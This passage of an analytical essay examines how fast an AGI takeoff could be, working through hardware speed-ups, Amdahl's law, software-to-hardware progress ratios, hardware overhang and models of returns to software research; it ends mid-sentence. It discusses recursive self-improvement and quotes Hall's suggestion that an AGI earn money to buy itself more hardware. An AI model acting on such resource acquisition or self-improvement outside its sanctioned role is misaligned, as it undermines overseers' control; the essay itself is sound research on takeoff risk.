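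The reply about light works for the claimed thousandfold speed-up, but not for much more. At a thousand times the brain's speed, a signal has about a microsecond to arrive, and in that time light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre. The AGI would therefore have to fit inside a large building, which is not hard to arrange. At a million times the brain's speed, it would have to fit inside a human head.

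Experiments are the hardest case for Loosemore and Goertzel, who admit that some can't be hurried. But laboratories complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, rather than that experiments take too long. Loosemore and Goertzel think it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limit on the speed of experiments at the same time as the limit on the supply of scientists, and they expect extra scientists to invent quicker experiments.

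Experiments can limit the speedup without any coincidence. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for an experiment. Scientists are the main bottleneck, as Loosemore and Goertzel say. But if the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over a month, so it runs only about ten times as fast. A clever AGI might find a way to shorten the experiment, but how much depends on the experiment, and we can't infer it from today's shortage of scientists.

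### Speeding up the agent, its environment or both

Hutter considers what happens when only part of the world speeds up. If an agent and its environment speed up equally, their interaction doesn't change. The inhabitants of a simulated world would notice only that the world outside appeared to slow down.

Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the agent. In Hutter's example of a worker whose colleagues reply slowly, faster colleagues would give the worker more information for each decision but less time, relative to events, to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but it gets fewer observations per hour of its own time. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much an agent can do with so little information.

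In an ordinary laboratory, an AGI running at a thousand times human speed would wait the equivalent of 2.7 years for the result of a one-day experiment. This delay may slow AI research less than chemistry or medicine, because much of an AI researcher's environment consists of programs, tests and training runs. If those also move to the faster hardware, the agent and most of its environment speed up together, while people, factories and customers stay as slow as before.

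Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs that behave identically is more intelligent, and finds no clear answer. He adds that more computation improves many AI algorithms but tends to stop helping on realistic learning problems.

### The fast-thinking dog

The best-known objection to arguments from speed is in Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Adapting an idea of Vinge's, Walsh writes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, which faster hardware may not shorten.

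Yampolskiy replies that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. This is true, but it counts more against IQ tests than against Walsh's argument, since a dog would do no better on a test with no time limit. Yampolskiy also points out that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it were sped up. In that example the program already works and only needs to run faster, whereas a dog has no known chess program to speed up.

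His boldest reply is that a dog might learn to play decent chess after thousands of years of training, because its brain is much like ours. He accepts that this will remain speculation until someone can test it on an accurate digital simulation of a dog.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers this better by suggesting that engineers might one day emulate a human brain on a computer. Speeding up the emulation would produce a fast human mind rather than a fast dog's. The argument for a hard takeoff also starts with an AGI that can already design AI, so the dog isn't a counterexample.

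Walsh's objection is a reason not to treat a thousandfold speed-up as a thousandfold gain in intelligence. If no human-level researcher could find the next better design, however long they had, then a faster human-level AGI couldn't find it either, just as the dog in Walsh's example gains no new abilities by thinking faster. His point about experience is weaker for AI systems, because a system that learns from recorded text can read as fast as its hardware allows.

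### When the condition fails

Engineers often make AI hardware faster by using numbers with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. On many AI chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations per second. But rounding the numbers in a neural network changes its outputs slightly, so strictly speaking the condition fails. A more sensible test is whether the score I falls by more than a negligible amount. In a smooth region it probably wouldn't fall much, although rounding changes billions of numbers at once.

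On long tasks, even a small loss of accuracy can cancel the gain in speed. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the system gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and so completes 37 percent of its attempts. Faster hardware that computes with lower-precision numbers lets it make twice as many attempts per day. If its reliability per step falls to 98.9 percent, it still completes about 1.8 times as many tasks as before. At 98.3 percent the gain is gone, and at 98 percent it completes about a quarter fewer tasks than on the slower hardware.

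Communication delays between machines limit the speed-up without making the answers worse. A large AI system runs on many machines that must exchange results. Suppose each step takes 1 millisecond of calculation and 0.1 milliseconds of communication. If the processors become a thousand times as fast but communication takes the same time, the step takes 0.101 milliseconds instead of 1.1, so the condition still holds, but the speed-up k is only about 11.

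The same can happen within a single machine. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes AI models that work through a long history in sequence. Today's chips are designed for tasks that split into many independent parts, but these models do inherently serial work that is slowed by memory. The researchers think little can be done to shorten the running time beyond reducing such overheads.

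An agent that must wait for events in the outside world also gets less than the full speed-up. A robot can't practise walking faster than its legs will move. Sometimes the extra speed does harm. A program that waits a fixed number of processor steps for another computer to reply will time out a thousand times sooner on a chip that is a thousand times as fast, and it may wrongly treat the other computer as broken. Some early computer games became unplayable on newer machines for a similar reason. Designers can fix this by using a real clock, so this exception to the condition isn't very important.

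### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic of these delays is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was concerned with adding processors to a computer. If a fraction s of the work can't go any faster, and the rest runs k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If s is 5 percent and k is 1,000, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. Infinitely fast hardware would raise it only to 20, because the 5 percent that the hardware doesn't speed up would still take as long as before.

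| Share of the work that can't speed up | Rest runs 10 times as fast | Rest runs 100 times as fast | Rest runs 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

These limits don't necessarily prevent a hard takeoff. In the earlier example, a hundred improvements of 5 percent each, at one a week, took nearly two years. If all the work ran a thousand times faster, they would take 17 hours. If 5 percent of each week's work can't be sped up, they take about five weeks, which is still a hard takeoff. If half of the work can't be sped up, they take almost a year.

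The speedup in AI research depends heavily on whether training runs get faster too. A hypothetical project might spend 20 percent of its time on thinking and writing code, 75 percent on waiting for training runs and tests, and 5 percent on waiting for people and deliveries. If only the thinking and coding become a thousand times faster, the project finishes 1.25 times as fast. If the training runs and tests also speed up by the same factor, it finishes about 20 times as fast.

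Training runs benefit most from faster chips, because a run consists of many small updates to the network, each starting from the result of the last. Using more chips lets each update use more data, but beyond some point this does little to reduce the number of updates needed. Extra chips are more useful for running separate experiments at the same time.

*Why AI may not foom* applies similar reasoning to the inside of a mind. If thinking is spread evenly over many modules, upgrading one achieves little. With twenty equal modules, making one infinitely fast speeds up the whole by only about 5 percent, and making nineteen a thousand times as fast speeds it up only twentyfold. This is a good objection to improving the software one module at a time. It matters much less for hardware, because a faster clock speeds up all the modules together, except where a module is waiting for data.

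Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same. But Sotala reports that John Gustafson noted in 1988 that people tend to use extra processors on larger problems, where the serial part is a smaller share of the work. A fast AGI might similarly think much longer about which experiments to run and then run fewer, though this would help only where thought can replace experiments.

Chip manufacturing would be harder to avoid. In a 1996 argument that Hutter quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles for every two years of research, and that AI systems do this research while running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and all the doublings together take no more than four years. Sotala expects this to continue only until it meets a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. If the first two years consist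 of eighteen months of design and six months of manufacturing, and only the design speeds up, then ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take eight years, five of them spent on manufacturing. Unless much faster hardware already exists when the AGI arrives, waiting for new chips would make this a soft takeoff.

### Whether new insight is serial

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that the most important part of research doesn't divide neatly among many workers. If all research did, faster chips and extra copies would be interchangeable. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions, a fraction ν of which are novel, meaning that an AI system can't reliably predict what the person directing it wants. A person has to specify the novel decisions, check the results and correct mistakes, so human effort grows in proportion to E, even though better AI systems reduce the effort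 per decision.

Liang extends this to recursive self-improvement. Developing new architectures and training methods is almost entirely novel work, and each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, so a higher clock speed helps but adding copies doesn't. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a researcher could do a year of such work in under four days. The takeoff might then seem fast to the people watching even if it was slow in the system's own time.

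Liang's model gives little support to the conclusion that a thousand copies of an AGI are worth much less than one copy running a thousand times as fast. Liang concedes that the proportional growth of effort is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows from adding up quantities already assumed to be proportional to E. The simulations draw random decisions under the same assumptions, so they were almost certain to give the same result.

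Liang also cites studies of real work. One is a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools on code they knew well. The trial used tools from early 2025, and Liang accepts that AI tools have improved substantially since. In any case, the trial measured the time it takes to direct AI tools, not whether one insight has to come before another.

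The model even counts against the claim in one respect, because Liang assumes that the decisions are roughly independent, and many workers can share independent decisions. In Liang's calculation for teams without AI, a task that would take one person about 5,000 units of time takes a hundred people 100 units, including coordination. The total effort grows with the task, but the work need not be serial.

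How much extra copies of an AGI speed up research depends on how the insights build on one another. Suppose a new design needs a hundred insights, each taking one researcher a year. If each builds on the last, a thousand copies still need a hundred years. If the insights form twenty separate chains of five, twenty copies need only five years. One AGI running a thousand times as fast needs about five weeks in either case, if it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Hanson's thousands of small insights may be closer to the separate chains, in which case copies would help a good deal.

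In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) give better support for the value of serial speed. They compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, several people can fill in different squares at once, but in a hard one each square may depend on the previous one, so extra people help little. They call a problem parallel if a network can solve it with a number of layers that grows only very slowly as the problem gets larger, without becoming impossibly wide. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions aren't parallel in this sense.

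Liu and colleagues also collect experimental results. On four mathematics benchmarks, a language model did better by writing one long chain of reasoning than by taking a majority vote over several shorter ones of the same total length. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with twice as many layers beat one that was sixteen times as wide.

These results show that serial steps can achieve more than the same amount of parallel computation, but they don't test research insight. Majority voting also uses copies poorly, because they could divide up the work or read one another's notes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns the hardest cases of each problem. A parallel method may solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or find good enough approximate answers.

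The distinction affects how to interpret figures for hardware progress. Sotala observed in 2012 that advances in computing power were increasingly parallel, and Liu and colleagues still called for faster serial processors in 2025. Doubling the number of chips in a data centre doubles its total computing power, but a single chain of thought may run no faster.

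## How the ratio of architecture to hardware progress sets the speed

The last premise of the argument for a hard takeoff is that the speed depends on how fast a system's architecture improves compared with its hardware. A simple model makes this exact. Let S be software efficiency and H the computing power the system uses, and define capability as

capability = S × H

AI researchers often call this product effective compute. If a better algorithm lets a system do the same work with half the computation, S doubles, and the gain is the same as from twice as many chips. (Unlike the intelligence score I, capability in this sense rises with computing power.)

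When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If software efficiency doubles three times a year and hardware once, capability doubles four times a year. With q for the ratio of software growth to hardware growth,

growth rate of capability = growth rate of hardware × (1 + q)

Suppose hardware doubles every two years. A thousandfold gain in capability is about ten doublings, so it takes about 20/(1 + q) years.

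| Ratio (q) | Software efficiency doubles every | A thousandfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 73 days | 1.8 years |
| 100 | 7 days | 72 days |

Of the ratios compared here, only 100 gives a hard takeoff. A thousandfold gain in six months requires a ratio of about 39, with software efficiency doubling every 19 days.

In 2007, Hall gave an early example of a ratio of zero, in which an AI that never changes its own design still becomes far faster than people, but only after a decade. He wrote that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on machinery of the same cost would run 1,000 times as fast through Moore's law alone, assuming that hardware speed doubles every year. It could then take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime output in a couple of weeks.

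The ratio of architecture to hardware progress determines the speed only for a given rate of hardware growth, because the ratio can also rise when hardware slows down. If software efficiency doubles every year and hardware every two years, the ratio is 2 and a thousandfold combined gain takes 6.6 years. If hardware instead doubles every twenty years, the ratio rises to 20, but the same gain takes 9.5 years.

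A constant ratio, however high, gives only exponential growth. At a ratio of 100, every thousandfold gain takes 72 days. For the growth rate to increase while hardware improves at a steady pace, the ratio has to rise. If it starts at 1 and doubles with every tenfold gain in capability, the first thousandfold gain takes 6.9 years, the second 16 months and the third about two months. Whether the ratio would rise like this depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research.

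### Why software can outrun chips

A new version of a program can run on every suitable machine as soon as it passes its tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced a new agent about every four hours. A new chip takes a year or more to design and months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes several years to build. A ratio of 10 or 100 is therefore not absurd, although a software change that requires a full training run can also take months.

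A single project can increase its hardware suddenly. A laboratory with 1 percent of the world's AI chips could in principle get ten times as many by outbidding other buyers, even if factories made no more. But it could get at most a hundred times as many this way, and then it would have to wait for factories to make more chips. While the laboratory is buying, its hardware grows faster, which lowers the ratio of architecture to hardware progress but speeds up the takeoff.

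### Bostrom's formula and Benthall's objection

Bostrom's formula, which divides optimization power by recalcitrance, helps to explain what the ratio depends on. Applied to software and hardware separately, with progress measured in doublings per year, it gives

q = (effort on software / resistance of software) ÷ (effort on hardware / resistance of hardware)

The ratio is high if software is easier to improve than hardware or if more of the effort goes into it.

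According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought resistance to improvement might be low because the algorithms might be missing only one insight, an AGI could learn a great deal by quickly reading the whole internet, and a project could buy far more hardware. Commenters on the post replied that developers would probably have used these resources already. One wrote that an AI able to read so fast would surely have read most of the internet on its way to human level, which has largely been true of language models. Another added that such gains happen only once, so they raise capability by a fixed factor without changing its later growth rate.

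Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examined how resistance might change as the system improves. If a system's optimization power is αI + β, where αI is its own contribution and β is that of outside researchers, and recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with intelligence, growth settles down to a constant number of points per year. Suppose a system starts at 1, does all the work itself, and at first improves by 1 point a year. With constant recalcitrance it reaches about 148 after five years. If half of the initial recalcitrance is fixed and the other half grows in proportion to intelligence, it reaches only about 9.

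Benthall is right that we can't tell from the formula whether recalcitrance will rise or fall for AI. But it is a little unfair to say, as Benthall does, that Bostrom doesn't mention that recalcitrance could increase with intelligence. Bostrom expected diminishing returns from several routes to greater intelligence, such as better diet and better organizations.

Whether growth is linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and Benthall himself notes that Bostrom gives intelligence no units. If every doubling of S × H adds the same number of points, linear growth in points is exponential growth in capability.

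Benthall's more specific objection is that algorithmic gains run out. He takes prediction as the test case because most other abilities depend on it, and models a predictor as a system that starts with some prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate the update more accurately, until the calculation is perfect.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
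- It can start from better prior beliefs, but Benthall thinks it has no intelligent way to choose them, because anything it learned from evidence would already be part of the update.
- It can get better data, for which it must deal with the outside world.

Once a system has perfected its algorithms, it needs faster hardware or better data to improve further. In the ratio model, q falls to zero and capability grows no faster than hardware, unless new data helps.

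We can know that Benthall's limit exists without knowing how far away it is. A system that could still improve its algorithms a millionfold would have room for two successive thousandfold gains before the limit mattered. His point about prior beliefs is also too strict. An architecture works much like a set of prior beliefs, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers found by experiment that transformers learn language better than recurrent networks do. This is the kind of improvement the argument for a hard takeoff is about, even if Benthall could call it learning from data.

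Data is the stronger part of his objection. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. The paper looks hard for a bottleneck that would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating and finds none convincing, but it accepts that a shortage of data would slow the explosion down. A long enough delay would turn a hard takeoff into a soft one.

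### Hall on buying hardware

A system that can't easily improve its algorithms can still earn money and buy better machines. Hall recommended this to a young AGI as part of his case against overnight takeoffs, based on a calculation in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He estimated that about 30,000 people worked on cognitive science and assumed that together they improved AI at the rate of Moore's law, which he took to be about 60 percent a year. An AI equal to one researcher would therefore improve itself by 0.002 percent a year. Its ability would double in about 35,000 years, whereas the hardware on sale would double in a little over one. Hall concluded that the AI would do much better to hire itself out as an accountant and buy a new computer every year.

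The AI also couldn't expect to catch up later by designing its own chips, because Intel can use the same advances and would improve as the AI did. Hall thinks that even an AI that is very good at chip design should sell its designs and buy software with the proceeds.

This is convincing for a lone AGI with an ordinary computer, but a large group is different. Hall imagines all 30,000 researchers resigning and spending their salaries to run 30,000 copies of an AI as good as they are. He assumes software improves at about the same rate as hardware, a ratio of 1, citing a few studies that found a "(very) rough parity". At that ratio, the workforce grows a thousandfold in just under six years, and from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in ten. Hall calls this an upper bound on self-improvement.

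Hall's estimate is an upper bound only if the ratio stays at 1. At a ratio of 10 and the same hardware growth, the thousandfold gain would take about a year. Hall also assumes that both growth rates stay constant while the workforce behind them becomes more than 160,000 times as large, which is hard to justify unless extra researchers contribute almost nothing.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats the choice between earning and self-improvement more generally. In its model, anyone can buy hardware, but each AI is the best designer of its own algorithms. Intelligence is the logarithm of S × H, so the AI should choose whichever activity gives the larger percentage gain in S or H. If a month of paid work would increase its hardware by 5 percent and a month of research would improve its algorithms by 2 percent, it should take the paid work. A small system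 can buy 5 percent more hardware for little money, but one with a million chips needs 50,000 more. Hall's advice therefore suits an AGI on rented servers better than one that already has a laboratory's largest cluster, which would probably gain more from improving its algorithms.

### The hardware overhang

The speed also depends on the hardware overhang, the surplus of computing power that may exist when the first AGI appears. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument in the work of Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. According to this argument, computers more powerful than the human brain will be cheap within a few decades, software for human-level AI will follow within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

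Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, questions whether good hardware quickly leads to good software. Since 1970, he writes, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. The bottleneck may be a series of rare insights, each of which depends on the one before. In that case, 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten years, though the total effort is the same.

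If hardware limits AI progress, the first AGI will appear as soon as some project can afford a machine big enough to run it. The project will have little computing power left over for extra copies, and at first the AGI's capability will grow only about as fast as hardware does.

If software holds AI back, the surplus of computing power can be large. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and researchers find the missing insight 20 years after hardware became sufficient. The money that once bought just enough computing power for an AGI now buys about 1,000 times as much. The AGI can therefore gain a factor of a thousand in computing power in the time it takes to install the software, even if the ratio of architecture to hardware progress is zero. Shulman and Sandberg conclude that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and gradual takeoff, while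 pessimists should expect a late and sharp one.

Their argument assumes that hardware keeps improving for all those years, that its owners will sell or rent it, and that extra hardware makes the AGI more effective, which is close to the hardware condition. It also assumes that the first working design needs only a small part of the surplus. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubted this last assumption because cheap hardware can partly substitute for good software, so developers would be unlikely to leave it idle.

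Modern AI mostly supports the commenter's view, since leading developers train their models on some of the largest clusters they can afford. Hall expected much the same in 2007. He thought only the top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that one of them running full time would only roughly match a normal person. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, this suggests a gradual takeoff.

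However, training creates a different kind of overhang, which exists on the day training ends even if the developer has used every chip it could get. Processing a word in training takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one afterwards. If a developer trains an AGI on 20 trillion words in 100 days, the same cluster could generate about 60 trillion words in the next 100 days, enough for around 700,000 copies that each produce ten words a second. The real number would be lower, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train, but even 70,000 copies would be a large research workforce.

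But if software arrives late because extra researchers hardly help, as Shulman and Sandberg suggest, extra copies of an AGI may hardly help either. The sharp takeoff in their late scenario must then come mainly from running each copy faster, or from insights that are easier to find once the first AGI exists.

### What current estimates give

To calculate the ratio, we need growth rates for software and hardware. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated software progress by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and follows an S-shaped curve. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then fitted

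capability score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the algorithms. They found k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the computation needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold each year.

The estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on k, which comes from three families of four models each. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x.

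In the same equation, a thousandfold gain in capability adds 0.168 × ln(1,000), or 1.16 points, slightly more than the 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is a big improvement, but it may not be enough to get from human level to far superhuman. If getting there took three such gains, all the times in the first table would triple, and the transition would take seven months even at a ratio of 100.

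Other estimates of software progress run from about 3x to 60x a year. An earlier analysis by Ho and others found 2.83x a year for language models between 2012 and 2023, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16x to 60x. Even estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between 3x and 4x a year. Two measure training efficiency, and the third measures the cost of running a model, which has fallen largely because developers train small models to imitate large ones. Lower running costs let an AGI run more copies of itself, but they don't make the next generation cheaper to train.

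Hardware growth depends just as much on what we count. The computation in the largest training runs has grown by about 5x a year. The computing power of leading clusters has grown by about 2.5x a year, and one reason for the gap is that developers have been training models for longer. Moore's law alone, at 32x in ten years, gives about 1.4x a year. We compare yearly factors by dividing their logarithms, so 3x against 5x gives ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68. The table shows the ratio for each combination, with the time for a thousandfold gain in brackets.

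| Software efficiency per year | Against training compute (5x) | Against leading clusters (2.5x) | Against Moore's law (1.4x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.68 (2.6 years) | 1.2 (3.4 years) | 3.2 (4.8 years) |
| 6x | 1.1 (2.0 years) | 2.0 (2.6 years) | 5.2 (3.2 years) |
| 16x | 1.7 (1.6 years) | 3.0 (1.9 years) | 8.0 (2.2 years) |
| 60x | 2.5 (1.2 years) | 4.5 (1.4 years) | 12 (1.6 years) |

None of these combinations gives a thousandfold gain in less than a year. In every row, the ratio rises from left to right only because hardware progress gets slower, so the highest ratio goes with the slowest growth.

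The difference between the columns comes mostly from spending. If training compute grows 5x a year and chips improve 1.4x, the other factor of 3.5 must come from buying more chips or using them for longer. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $44 billion in three years. Chips for AI have improved somewhat faster than Moore's law, at roughly 1.6x a year, which makes the cost lower but still very large. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. When it levels off, the ratio will move towards the right-hand column and progress will slow down, unless software improves faster.

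Some evidence suggests that the ratio has already risen. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.352 points a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. If training compute grew 5x a year throughout, it contributed about 0.27 points a year, so the ratio would have risen from about 0.3 to 1.5. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are probably part of the reason, though the estimated change came several months before they arrived. Ho and colleagues' method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Under realistic conditions, it needed two or three months to detect a doubling of the pace, and by then a takeoff at a ratio of 100 could have produced its first thousandfold gain.

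### Gains that depend on scale

The calculation assumes that S and H are separate, so that a better algorithm multiplies capability by the same factor on small and large machines. Ho and colleagues made this assumption because they lacked the data to test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it is probably false for the most important algorithm of the past decade.

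The researchers tried to account for an estimate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the computation by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, like interacting components in an NK landscape. Even with generous allowances for improvements the researchers didn't test, the total for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

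Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high loss, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. If the trend holds up to the scale of 2023 training runs, the first transformers would be about 352 times as efficient as LSTMs there. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at larger scales, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. Those gains total 3,360x, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

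If they are right, much of what looks like steady software progress came from running an old idea on more hardware. They estimate that the efficiency of modern transformers, measured against LSTMs, grows by 63 percent a year when compute budgets grow 4.1x a year. At that rate, even with no new inventions, every tenfold increase in compute makes the measured advantage about 2.2 times as large.

It also makes the ratio ill-defined. For the same series of models, software efficiency grows 63 percent a year if the baseline is an LSTM and not at all if it is a standard transformer. With compute growing 4.1x a year, the ratio is 0.35 for the LSTM baseline and zero for the transformer. The ratio also depends on model size. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small models may have gained only about 20x from algorithms in a decade, against 32x from Moore's law, a ratio of 0.86. For the largest models,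 the estimate of 22,000x gives a ratio of 2.9.

These results also have weaknesses. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. Researchers have spent far more time learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also ends before reasoning models, which by one estimate brought gains equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. But the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25 percent either way.

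Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured gain, and adds that most software progress might come from better data. It warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could shift certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of model design and data by pairing designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with training data of different ages. The data ranged from a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), to far larger collections from 2025 that software had filtered for usefulness. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, and better models for much less. If this is even partly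 right, software efficiency overstates progress in architecture, and the true ratio of architecture to hardware progress is lower than the table suggests. An AI could still improve data filtering on its own, but that would improve its training data rather than its design.

Scale-dependence is a particular problem for a system trying to improve faster than its hardware. If the best algorithms show their full value only in large training runs, software progress slows when compute stops growing. Such algorithms are also harder to find, because in a small test they may look only slightly better than the old ones, or even worse. An AGI that tested thousands of designs in small training runs might reject the one that would help it most at full scale.

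## Whether software can improve fast on fixed hardware

Suppose an AGI never gets another chip. The ratio of architecture to hardware progress is then infinite whether its software efficiency doubles every week or every century, so we can no longer use the ratio to judge how fast a takeoff would be. The speed depends on how fast the software improves at first, and on whether each improvement shortens the wait for the next.

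### The standard model

Economists who study this case mostly adapt a model of how ideas accumulate, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the adaptation. If S is software efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, then

rate of increase of S = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, a team of fixed size takes about 1.3 times as long over each doubling of S as it took over the one before.

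Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies, so L grows in proportion to S. On fixed hardware this gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also makes ideas harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Researchers usually compare the two effects using the returns to software research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In this model, whether machines that can design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion depends on r, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow.

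The table gives results for λ = 0.6 when the first doubling takes three months.

| β | r | Ten doublings (about 1,000x) | Thirty doublings (about a billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 17 months | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 22 months | 39 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 30 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 61 months | 106 years |

Even when r is 1.5, the first thousandfold gain takes nearly a year and a half, which is too slow for a hard takeoff. The second takes a little over four months and the third about one month. A takeoff could therefore look soft for its first year and then become hard, with no change in the process behind it.

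All these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If it took nine days instead of three months, ten doublings would take six months at an r of 0.75, even though growth slowed throughout. An r above 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff. At 3x a year, a typical estimate of recent progress, software efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. With λ at 0.6, a developer would need about 4.7 times as much research labour to cut that to three months, and more than 200 times as much to cut it to nine days. If each copy were worth one person, the 70,000 copies in the earlier example would give a laboratory of 1,000 researchers about 70 times as much labour.

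The model also uses S for both the compute needed to train a system and the compute needed to run copies of it. A new training method might halve the training compute without reducing the compute each copy needs to run, in which case the workforce would not grow.

### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make a rough estimate of r. It assumes software progress of 3x a year. It also puts growth in research effort at 3x a year, because staff at leading AI companies grew by two to three times a year and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3 times. This gives an r of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

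The result is neat partly because of rounding. Gundlach and colleagues estimated software progress of only 1.5x a year for small models, which would make r about 0.37. One estimate for all stages of development is 10x a year, which would make r 2.1. Research effort may also have started to grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work rose a hundredfold in six months. If software progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than they assume.

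Other estimates of r are no more precise. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describe the earlier evidence as imperfect and mixed across different kinds of software. These ranges include both 0.75, which gives a century in the table above, and 1.2, which gives a little over three years. The model is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1, where most of the central estimates fall.

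Another problem with applying any of these estimates to fixed hardware is that they are based on the progress of researchers who had more computing power every year, which an AGI limited to its existing chips would not have.

### Compute as a second input

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If an AGI runs a thousand times as many researchers without adding chips, they have to share the same computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how readily labour can replace compute. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If they barely change the mix, σ is near 0.

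Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

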